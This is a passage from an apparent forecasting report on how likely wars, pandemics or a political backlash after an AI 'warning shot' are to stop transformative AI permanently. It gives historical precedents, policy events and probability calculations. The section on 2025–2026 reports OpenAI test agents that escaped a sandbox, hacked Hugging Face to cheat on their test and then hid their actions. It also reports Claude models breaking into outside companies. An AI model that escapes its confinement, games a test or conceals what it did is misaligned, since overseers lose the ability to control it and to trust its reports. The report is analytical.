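War can also make technology advance faster. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built it, employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Hendrycks and colleagues put its cost at about 0.4% of US GDP. Without the war, governments would probably have spent far less and taken much longer. A government that feared losing a war might speed up AI by paying for data centres, overriding planning rules and ordering companies to work together.

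The United States could do this because no enemy could bomb its factories. The project needed huge amounts of electricity, and it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury when copper was short. Germany had excellent physicists and discovered fission first, but it was short of materials and under attack, and it never came close to a bomb. The war sped up the technology in the United States, where industry was intact, but held it back in Germany, which was losing its industrial base.

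No country today can make advanced AI chips on its own. The designs come mostly from American companies, the most advanced chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, much of the memory from South Korea, and the finished processors from Taiwan. A war between great powers could cut off several of these supplies at once. Extra spending also has less room to help than it did in 1942, because American technology companies already spend well over 1% of US GDP on data centres and chips each year.

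A limited war, or a long rivalry without war, is more likely to speed AI up. The Iran war damaged data centres in the Gulf, but it may also have persuaded governments that military AI is worth buying. In the worked example, doubling the speed of AI progress from the halfway point lowers the chance that a catastrophe stops transformative AI from 6.1% to 3.7%. If the rivalry that caused the acceleration also doubles the hazard at every level in the second half, the chance returns to 6.1%.

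## Disasters that stop AI through political reaction

Pandemics, cyberattacks and wars could stop transformative AI by destroying the factories and killing the people needed to build it. A much smaller disaster could stop it if governments responded by banning it. The disaster would not have to kill billions of people, because a ban could stop AI even though the engineers, chip factories and designs would all survive. But governments can change their minds, so a ban is easier to undo than a collapse.

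A warning shot is a harmful AI event, short of total disaster, that changes what governments or the public will allow. For a warning shot to prevent transformative AI, five things have to happen:

1. AI does serious harm, or seems to.
2. The public and governments blame AI for it.
3. They decide that the danger is more capable AI, and not just one company, product or criminal.
4. Governments make rules that stop AI development short of the transformative threshold.
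5. Every country able to continue enforces those rules permanently.

The first step is the most likely, since experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought a deadly or very costly AI event more likely than not by 2050. Even if each later step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, only about 6% of such events would end in a permanent worldwide ban.

### What disasters did to other technologies

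People who expect a warning shot to change everything often talk about a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. Chernobyl and three other disasters give some idea of how far a political reaction can go.

| Disaster | Deaths | A strong reaction | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None directly | Sweden voted to phase out nuclear power | Sweden still runs six reactors |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | At least 3,800 | India and the US passed new safety laws | World pesticide use doubled between 1990 and 2022 |
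| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months, perhaps 4,000 in all | Italy closed all its reactors | World nuclear output rose by more than half |
| Jesse Gelsinger, 1999 | 1 | US regulators halted gene therapy trials | The US approved several gene therapies from 2017 |

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, and American utilities then ordered no new reactors for about thirty years. The accident was only part of the reason, since orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose. Utilities also finished many of the reactors they had started, so American nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990. Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power a year after the accident and planned to close every reactor by 2010, but its parliament voted that year to allow new ones.

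Chernobyl was far worse, but countries reacted to it very differently. Italy closed its last reactors by 1990 and has produced no nuclear power since, although its government proposed a return in 2025. Ukraine, where the disaster happened, stopped building new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later, and Chernobyl's last reactor ran until 2000. China had no commercial reactors in 1986 and now has nearly 60. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has roughly halved since the mid-1990s, so the technology is less important than its supporters hoped, but no disaster came close to ending it.

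Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators stopped the university's trials, and in 2003 they paused about 30 others after children in a French trial developed leukaemia. China approved a gene therapy for sale that year. In the United States, the first approval for an inherited disease came 18 years after Gelsinger's death. Researchers used much of that time to find safer viruses for carrying genes into cells, and the laboratory of James Wilson, who had led the institute that ran Gelsinger's trial, discovered some of the most useful ones. The reaction set gene therapy back for a long time in one country, and the technology improved during that time.

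The gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed far more people than Chernobyl did directly, yet it did not slow the chemical industry. People blamed the owner, Union Carbide, and its badly maintained plant. Hardly anyone concluded that the world should stop making pesticides, because farmers depended on them.

The Hindenburg fire, which killed 36 people in 1937, helped to end passenger airship travel. But aeroplanes were already faster and began carrying passengers across the Atlantic two years later, so travellers gave up very little. Italy could likewise replace its few reactors with gas and imported electricity. A country that gave up advanced AI while its rivals kept it would have no such substitute.

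### Whether people would blame AI

If somebody used AI to start a pandemic, the public might never find out. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and a virus designed with a chatbot's help might carry no trace of that help. The evidence would be in the user's conversations, which could be spread across several accounts and models, or stored on a private computer if the user had downloaded the model.

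Companies can also keep smaller incidents private, which prevents the public from reacting to them. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that the disclosure laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk catastrophic harm. An OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents like the company's escaped agents, described below, had been happening internally for a while.

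People may also blame AI for things it did not do. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reported growing concern about AI after a run of failures hit email, banking and air travel in November 2026, although American officials had concluded that the failures were unconnected and not a cyberattack. A ban could therefore follow a disaster that would have happened without AI. Such a ban would still prevent transformative AI, but the disaster would not count as caused by AI under the counterfactual test.

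### Whether people would draw the right lesson

Many researchers think a disaster could lead to much stricter rules. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes a common expectation that costly measures will not be politically possible until there have been harmful incidents or near misses. On this view, governments are bad at acting against abstract dangers but can respond to a failure that has already happened.

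Some of the people who most want a halt doubt that a disaster would bring one about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's companion website, they argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that leaves people able to respond will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People could then easily decide that the weaker AI was the whole problem.

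They imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI model into helping make a bioweapon. AI companies could use the disaster as a reason to build more capable AI. They could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI for defence, or that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to notice it, so the next one should be smarter.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Experts had warned for years about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and millions of people then died in a pandemic that may have started in a laboratory. They thought this should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, even without proof of a laboratory origin. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such experiments, but there was little international coordination, and the subject had become more politically divisive.

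They also give an example of how a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to stop superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way, so the reaction would depend less on what the disaster proved than on who had a plan ready.

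The political reaction also depends on the kind of harm. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which were attributed to malicious actors. The obvious response to a crime committed with AI is to catch the criminal and improve the safeguards, whereas an accident in which an AI system acted against its makers' wishes gives people more reason to blame the technology itself.

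### How governments reacted in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 several families blamed chatbots for relatives' suicides. California responded that October with a law requiring companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The company argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Neither case led to limits on how capable AI could become.

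In 2026 a demonstration of what AI could do had more effect, even though no disaster had happened. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in American policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking ability in April. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but on 12 June the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared that hostile users could get around their safeguards.

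The order banned use by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. The government ended the restrictions on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Bove (2026) concludes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this restored the earlier status quo, although Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release. The case shows how quickly a government can stop the use of a model that one company controls. But the order did not apply to other companies' models, and it lasted 18 days.

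The most alarming incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing, in a supposedly isolated environment, how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service they used to download approved software and exploited it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find material that would help them cheat on the test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter, the president of METR, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and roughly 700 took part in the attack. They then spent days trying to hide what they had done.

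Nobody was hurt, but the incident was close to what safety researchers had long warned about. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In those cases a contractor had left internet access open by mistake.

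Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents in structured tests. The breach that prompted the bill began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not cover it.

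Some critics thought lawmakers were learning the wrong lesson. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames self-serving hype about AI "going rogue" for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Bill Gates dismissed the debate about kill switches, arguing that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He asked for mandatory monitoring instead.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. In September the Senate blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's bill to require a shutdown mechanism. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but senators did not expect his bill or the others to advance (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). By the end of September, talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President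 Trump called the issue a "hoax". Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any moratorium, saying the United States would lose its lead over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

The politics of AI may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party thinks AI's rapid growth demands action, though Trump can veto its bills. Most of the bills under discussion concern testing, reporting and shutdown powers, and would make AI development more careful without ending it.

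Voters seem to want the same thing. In February 2026, before any of that year's incidents, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%. A ban might therefore become popular if a disaster discredited the standards. The poll came before the Hugging Face incident, and answers can change quickly after a disaster.

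### Whether a warning shot could speed AI up

A disaster shows people how powerful AI is, and some of them will want that power. The Minab strike led the American military to use more AI to check its intelligence. A pandemic would also create huge demand for AI that could design vaccines.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a warning shot might not slow a race to AGI. In a simplified version of the argument, the winner gains a prize V and the loser gains nothing, but a disaster costs both of them D, whoever causes it. Let π be the probability that the winner's AI is safe. The expected payoffs are

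Winning: πV − (1 − π)D

Losing: −(1 − π)D

The advantage of winning is πV, because D cancels out. If V is 100 and π is 90%, winning is worth 90 more than losing whether D is 100 or 500. If a warning shot convinces both sides that a disaster would be five times as bad, it still gives neither a reason to let the other win.

The effect is worse if each side thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of building safe AI at 95% and its rival's at 90%. The advantage of winning then rises from 100 to 120 as D rises from 100 to 500, so a developer that fears a disaster more has a stronger reason to win.

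This argument compares winning with losing, but not with a future in which nobody builds AGI. If two equal rivals race with π at 90%, each can expect a payoff of 35 when D is 100, but −5 when D is 500. With D at 500, both would prefer a treaty that stopped the race and left each with a payoff of 0. But a rival that broke the treaty and won could expect a payoff of 40, so each would be tempted to break it. A warning shot can therefore make countries want an agreement without making them trust it. The paper concludes that a warning shot matters only if it leads to a change in the payoffs, such as making developers pay for the damage they cause. Senator Josh Hawley proposed that kind of liability at the September hearing.

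### Forecasts of warning shots

The few published forecasts are rough guesses, and they use different definitions. One AI safety researcher gave a 12% chance that there will ever be a sudden event, widely blamed on AI, that is at least a tenth as shocking and deadly as the September 11 attacks, which would mean about 300 deaths. The researcher also imagined a warning shot in 2023 in a world on course for AGI in 2050, and gave an 85% chance that it would make no major difference to humanity's prospects, 12% that it would make them much worse, and 3% that it would make them much better.

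Another forecaster used a looser definition and put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%. This forecaster then estimated a 50% chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would make the difference between disaster and a good future. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 0.7%.

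Neither forecast is about a permanent ban, but both suggest that the difficult part comes after the warning shot. An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute offers similar evidence. Sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They raised it only to 0.25% when asked to suppose that a series of escalating AI incidents had killed 100,000 people or done more than $10 billion in damage. Some may have expected a strong government response to reduce the danger, but the small increase gives little reason to think such incidents would convince sceptics to support a ban.

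### Whether being stopped would be bad

"Catastrophe" in "stopping catastrophe" refers to the disaster, and people disagree about whether the ban that follows would be good or bad. Someone who thinks transformative AI would probably kill everyone would welcome a permanent ban despite its terrible cause. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of killing eight billion people, preventing it would save an expected 1.6 billion lives, far more than the million people who might die in the disaster that led to the ban.

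This calculation leaves out how AI might benefit people if it went well, which is the basis of Bostrom's case for speed. And the disaster counts as a benefit only if it causes a ban that would not otherwise have happened.

Even people who want to halt AI development do not usually want to wait for a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against hoping for a minor catastrophe, since it may never come or may have the wrong effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions that someone who wanted to keep limits on AI in place could deliberately cause incidents.

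These disagreements do not affect the forecast, because a permanent ban counts as "never" whether or not people welcome it. But anyone using the forecast to decide how much to worry about AI needs to separate scenarios where civilization collapses from those where society bans AI and recovers.

### Why a ban must hold everywhere and forever

When Italy gave up nuclear power, France kept its reactors running. Similarly, if most countries banned AI development, a single country that continued could still build transformative AI, and the rest of the world would then have it or live with its effects. Suppose ten countries are able to build it, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its ban for fifty years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%. Their decisions would probably be connected, because powerful countries could punish anyone who broke the ban.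 But if one powerful country broke it, the others would have a strong reason to follow.

At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause AI development if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, because a government that controls the internet so tightly seems unlikely to let AI agents operate freely. His argument is a reason to expect China to control how people use AI, but it is much weaker evidence that China would stop building more capable systems. China might be more willing to stop if a disaster happened there.

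The harder condition is that the restrictions must last. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted any rules that delayed transformative AGI past 2043, but most rules that would do that could be gone by 2100. Proposed agreements usually include plans for ending them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses what evidence should persuade governments to relax their limits, and treats years without AI incidents as weak evidence for doing so. Memories of the disaster would also fade over the decades, as happened in Sweden.

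A ban can last forever only if it becomes harder to break over time, and there are reasons to expect it to become easier. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as the hardware spreads, the algorithms improve and companies release dangerous models. If transformative AI would cost $1 trillion to build today and the cost halved every two years, it would cost about $1 billion after twenty years, which many companies and nearly every government could afford. A ban that covered research and chipmaking would slow the fall in cost, but governments would have to keep enforcing it against smaller and smaller projects.

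Some bans do last. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. But hardly anyone has much to gain from cloning a person, whereas the first country to break a ban on AI could gain a lead over the others.

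## How likely such a catastrophe is

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how likely weaker AI is to help cause a disaster after which transformative AI is never built. Several published forecasts cover part of this question. Their headline estimates range from under 1% to 62% because they differ in which kinds of disaster they count and whether they include disasters that only delay transformative AI.

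### What Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated

The fullest attempt to estimate the probability of disasters before transformative AI is the 2023 contest entry by Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. Five of their ten probabilities are for disruptions that might delay transformative AGI past their deadline. They estimated each one for a world that would otherwise have met the deadline.

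| Disruption | Chance that it delays transformative AGI past 2042 |
|---|---|
| Human regulation | 30% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 10% |
| War | 30% |
| Pandemics | 10% |
| Severe depression | 5% |

The chance of avoiding all five is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 38%

A world on course for transformative AGI therefore had a 62% chance of missing the deadline because something went wrong.

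The war figure combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would cause enough delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the 40% higher than they would have for a world without rapid AI progress, because they thought the prospect of transformative AGI would raise tensions. They also raised the risk of engineered pandemics, because early AGIs might help people make pathogens. Engineered pandemics account for about 5 of the 10 percentage points for pandemics. Most AI forecasts, by contrast, do not treat AI progress and disaster as connected.

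The row "Delay caused by AI itself" is mostly not about disasters, although it sounds like the most relevant one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind a delay that requires no deaths, in which early AGIs that are very capable but expensive see danger ahead and choose to slow progress or persuade people to slow it.

All five figures concern delay, and most of the delays would be temporary. Sanders wrote in the online discussion of the paper that losing TSMC would probably set transformative AI back by "a handful of years". He and Allyn-Feuer put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, about a hundred times their 0.4% for 2043. They expected the world to build it much later, even allowing for disruptions.

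The figures also depend on how close to the 2043 deadline transformative AGI would arrive without these events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it would be hard to build, so they expected that if it came by 2043 at all, it would come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would make it miss the deadline. Sanders said that if it turned out to be easy to build, and so was due years before the deadline, these events would be much less likely to derail it.

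A shorter timeline also leaves less time for a severe war to start. A 40% chance over twenty years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 2.6% a year, or a 16% chance over seven years. If one severe war in a hundred ended AI development for good, the chance of a permanent stop would be about 0.4% over twenty years and 0.16% over seven. The one-in-a-hundred figure is made up, and it affects the result far more than anything in the table.

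### How readers attacked the method

Several readers doubted that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had made each of their ten probabilities conditional on the earlier ones, and one gave Taiwan as an example. The fifth step is a massive increase in the production of chips and power. By then, many countries would probably have advanced factories, so a war over Taiwan would do less harm to AI than it would today. The reader thought 30% was reasonable if the world still depended on Taiwan, but not if the earlier steps had already happened.

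Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that their odds might be too high because they had anchored on today's distribution of factories. But he defended the method as a whole, saying their conditional probabilities already differed greatly from their unconditional ones because they expected factories to be built much faster in a world close to AGI than overall.

The same reader raised a problem about timing. If the first five steps have all happened, transformative AGI exists, and no later war can delay it. If they have not, it is unclear why the pandemic estimate should assume that AGI is available to help make a pathogen. Sanders answered that the disruptions apply to worlds where the first five steps would be completed if nothing interfered. He also expected expensive or uneven AGI to exist for quite some time before transformative AGI. During that time, an AI could help make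 a pathogen while still costing too much to replace most workers. This reply seems right, and it describes the period in which weaker AI could cause a catastrophe that stops transformative AI from being built.

Readers also complained that the list contains only events that slow AI down. One thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war came early enough for extra spending to have an effect. The reader who had raised the Taiwan problem proposed an alternative model with three parts:

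1. the chance of being on track if nothing extreme happens, p
2. the chance that something knocks a world off track, d
3. the chance that something extreme puts an off-track world back on track, r

The chance of arrival by the deadline is then

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

With Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers, p is about 1% and 1 − d is 38%. For r, the reader imagined an international race like the space race, an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that greatly increases AI funding. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on track, r and the whole forecast are both about 14%, more than thirty times the original 0.4%. If each has only a 1% chance, the forecast still rises to about 3%.

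Sanders replied that they had not explicitly given any probability to such events, and that doing so was very reasonable and leads to much higher numbers. He did not endorse the 5% figures, which the reader admitted might be too generous. A world that is off track may be decades from transformative AI, so a boom would have to move it much further than a depression would have to move a world that was barely on track.

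The three-part model matters much less to a forecast of whether transformative AI will ever be built. A race or a boom can bring transformative AI forward, which leaves less time for a disaster to come first, but it cannot restart AI development that has ended for good. Most of d also drops out, because a delay past 2043 no longer counts as a failure. That leaves only the small part of d in which AI development ends permanently, which neither side in the discussion estimated.

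### Forecasts of neighbouring events

In November 2020, readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, answered the more relevant question of whether an existential catastrophe will happen before anyone builds AGI. The question explicitly excluded events that would only slow AI down. The 100 answers averaged about 12%.

That number is high, but it doesn't measure the chance that weaker AI causes a catastrophe that stops transformative AI from being built. The question covered every cause, so an asteroid or a nuclear war unrelated to AI would count. It used Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes some disasters that would not stop AI and leaves out some that would. Averages are sensitive to a few extreme answers. If 90 people said 4% and ten said 80%, the average would also be about 12%. At least one participant gave 1%, along with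 a 70% chance of another AI winter before AGI.

The answers also date from a time when most people expected AGI much later. If a typical respondent had thirty years in mind, 12% corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.4% a year. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in AI safety, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The same annual risk over the seven years to 2033 gives about 3%. This assumes the risk has stayed the same, but respondents in 2020 could not have known how much biology chatbots can now explain.

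A pair of forecasts from 2022 offers an indirect estimate. Eleven people with strong forecasting records gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, on the condition that no catastrophe prevents it first. Without that condition, they gave AGI a 73% chance by the same year. If the two questions had been about the same technology, the ratio would imply that a catastrophe prevents it about 10% of the time:

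1 − 0.73/0.81 ≈ 10%

But the questions defined the technology differently, and the second definition was probably harder to meet, which could explain some or all of the gap. The group did not set out to estimate the gap, and an error of three points in either number could move the 10% to anywhere between about 6% and 14%.

Other forecasts give more information about AI's role and less about timing. Metaculus forecasters, as described earlier, gave a 25% chance that AI failure will be the cause if a global catastrophe happens. They did not have to specify whether the AI would be weaker than transformative AI, so someone who expects a superintelligence to take over in 2040 could give the same answer as someone who expects a weaker chatbot to help a terrorist start a pandemic in 2028. Such a pandemic also might not count as an AI failure.

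The site's forecasters have also estimated how likely each kind of catastrophe is, and the table gives their estimates from September 2023. In these estimates, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and a near-extinction is a catastrophe that goes on to reduce the population by at least 95% within 25 years.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that become near-extinctions |
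|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the most useful here. The forecasters thought an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would more likely than not kill nearly everyone, which suggests they were mostly imagining a very powerful AI. They thought at most one in twenty catastrophes caused by pathogens or nuclear war, the ways weaker AI could most easily cause one, would come close to extinction.

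One reason to distrust these low numbers is that a forecaster who wrongly predicts humanity's survival loses no points, because nobody will be left to score the question. A user of the site joked that the best strategy is therefore to give extinction the lowest probability allowed. Someone else replied that the points are worthless on this timescale anyway. Another user multiplied the chances that the site will exist in 2100, that a given forecaster will be alive, and that the forecaster will still care, and got about one in 10,000. Forecasters therefore have little to gain from either gaming the question or thinking hard about it.

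A 2022 tournament paid people to forecast existential risks and debate them with one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in a relevant field gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction amounts to 0.13% per decade, and the experts' 6% to about 0.8%. These extinction figures include extinction caused by transformative AI, which is probably a large part of the total, and exclude disasters that humanity survives.

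| Forecast | Result | Only before transformative AI? | AI's part separated? | Only permanent stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on war | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| LessWrong readers | 12% | Before AGI | No | Roughly |
| Metaculus | 25% of catastrophes | No | Yes, but only failures | No |
| *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, superforecasters | 1% by 2100 | No | No | Extinction only |

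Combining these forecasts would not give a reliable estimate. Multiplying the superforecasters' 9% by 25%, for example, gives a 2.3% chance of a catastrophe from AI failure by 2100, but different people made the two forecasts at different times and may have imagined very different futures. The result also covers both weaker and transformative AI, and it includes disasters that only delay AI development.

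### A rough estimate for pandemics

A simple calculation shows the assumptions more clearly. For a small yearly risk,

chance of being stopped ≈ yearly risk of the disaster × chance that it stops AI for good × years until transformative AI

The best-documented starting point is the 1.5% yearly risk from the first expert panel on engineered pandemics. Suppose that one such epidemic in a hundred would end AI development for good, and that transformative AI is ten years away. The chance of being stopped is

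0.015 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.15%

If one epidemic in ten would end AI development, the chance of such a catastrophe is 1.5%. The second panel's estimate of 0.2% a year, made after it saw the Active Site results, gives lower probabilities.

| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.01% would stop AI | 1% would stop AI | 10% would stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1.5% | 0.0015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

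These totals include epidemics that people would have caused without AI. Counting only the part that AI adds lowers 1.5% to 1.2% and 0.15% to 0.12%, which is a trivial change compared with the differences between the columns.

The chance that an epidemic would stop AI is by far the most uncertain input. Guesses could easily run from one in a million to one in ten, a factor of 100,000. By comparison, the two panels' median estimates of the chance of an epidemic differ by a factor of about 7.5, and reasonable guesses about when transformative AI will arrive run from perhaps three years to thirty, a factor of ten. Better laboratory trials would narrow the range for the chance of an epidemic, but they would barely narrow the range for the overall estimate.

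The 2023 forecasts put some limits on the middle factor. They imply that only about 5% of engineered pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity would become near-extinctions. But the panels' epidemics start at 100,000 deaths, and most would kill far fewer than 800 million people. If one in ten killed that many, about 0.5% of all the epidemics would become near-extinctions. Even if all of them killed that many, the share would be 5%. So a 10% chance of stopping AI makes sense only if AI development could also end in some milder way, such as a permanent ban or a collapse that left hundreds of millions of people alive.

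The site's direct forecast of near-extinction from engineered pathogens is lower still, at 0.07% by 2100, or about 0.01% per decade if spread evenly. It predates the results that showed AI matching expert virologists, but it would have to be too low by a factor of fifteen for 0.15% per decade to be right. An error that large could easily happen with probabilities this small.

### Uncertain inputs and averages

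An estimate of "one in a hundred" for the middle factor may be an average of very different possibilities, rather than a belief that the true share is about 1%. A forecaster who sees a 90% chance that practically no epidemic could stop AI and a 10% chance that one in ten could would also estimate about 1%. The forecaster should use this average but expect new evidence to move it sharply, to nearly zero or nearly 10%.

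Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the inputs are connected. An AI that makes epidemics more common by helping skilled scientists may also make them deadlier. Suppose a forecaster thinks two futures are equally likely. In the mild one, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, and 0.1% of epidemics would stop AI. In the severe one, the figures are 2.7% and 1.9%. The averages are 1.5% and 1%, as in the calculation above, and multiplying them over ten years gives 0.15%. Calculating the risk in each future separately and then averaging gives 0.26%, nearly all of it from the severe future. Treating AI progress and disaster as independent is a larger version of the same mistake.

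### Adding war and political reaction

The same chain applies to the other routes, though with even less evidence. For nuclear war, the 2.86% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.04% a year. A political ban can start from a much smaller event. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey gives a 62% chance of a deadly or very costly AI event by 2050, which is about 4% a year if the risk is constant.

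The middle column of the next table is pure assumption. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would hit the chip-making countries hardest, so a 10% chance that it would stop transformative AI may be reasonable. For a ban, even generous guesses at each political step after the event gave about 6%. There is no precedent for a permanent worldwide ban on a technology that so many governments and companies want, so one in a thousand seems closer.

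| Starting event | Yearly risk | Chance that it stops AI for good | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 1.5% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity | 0.04% | 10% | 0.04% |
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 4% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The total is about 0.23%. Cyberattacks have no row because they would most likely stop AI by starting a war or provoking a ban. The rows overlap a little because an AI-assisted epidemic also counts as an AI event. The first two rows also include disasters in which AI plays no part, which could make up most of the nuclear war risk.

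Multiplying each middle factor in the table by ten gives a total of about 2%, or 2.3% before allowing for the small chance that two disasters both happen. For nuclear war, this means assuming that AI development never recovers. Dividing each factor by ten gives 0.02%. Although this range is wide, a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 99.9% chance of eventually arriving needs a reason to be at the low end. The 12% from LessWrong is far above the range. A longer wait, non-AI causes and Ord's broader definition could explain much of the gap, and the rest is probably disagreement about how fragile civilisation is.

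### What shorter timelines do

If transformative AI is three years away instead of ten, the 0.15% estimate for pandemics falls to 0.045%, because the simple chain multiplies a fixed yearly risk by the number of years. But whether the yearly risk is fixed depends on why the timeline is shorter.

A forecaster may expect transformative AI sooner because they think progress will be faster from now on. In the earlier worked example, where the hazard rises with capability, halving the time to transformative AI from ten years to five cut the chance that a catastrophe stops it from 6.1% to 3.1%. This is almost the same effect as in the simple chain.

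Or the forecaster may have learned that today's AI is more capable than they thought and is already halfway to the threshold, with progress continuing at the old speed. Five years remain in this case too, but they are the five most dangerous. The chance of being stopped is 5.1%, barely less than before, even though the wait has halved.

The news of 2025 and 2026 was about both the present level of AI and the pace of progress. OpenAI's o3 matching the virologists years earlier than forecasters expected was news about the level, and the speed at which cyber abilities improved was news about the pace. So a forecaster who shortened their timeline because of such results should lower their estimate of the risk of a stopping catastrophe by less than the simple chain suggests. They might even raise it if the results also showed that a given level of AI is more dangerous than they had assumed.

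### What survival so far shows

No disaster has stopped AI development, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low because the dangerous period has barely begun. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is equally likely to be 1.5% or 0.2%. The chance of two years without one is 97.0% at the higher risk and 99.6% at the lower. After two such years, the forecaster's confidence in the higher estimate should fall from 50% to about 49.3%.

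The odds on the higher estimate would halve only after about 53 years without a deliberately caused epidemic, and few forecasters expect to have that long. A single epidemic that investigators traced to a deliberate release would multiply those odds by 7.5.

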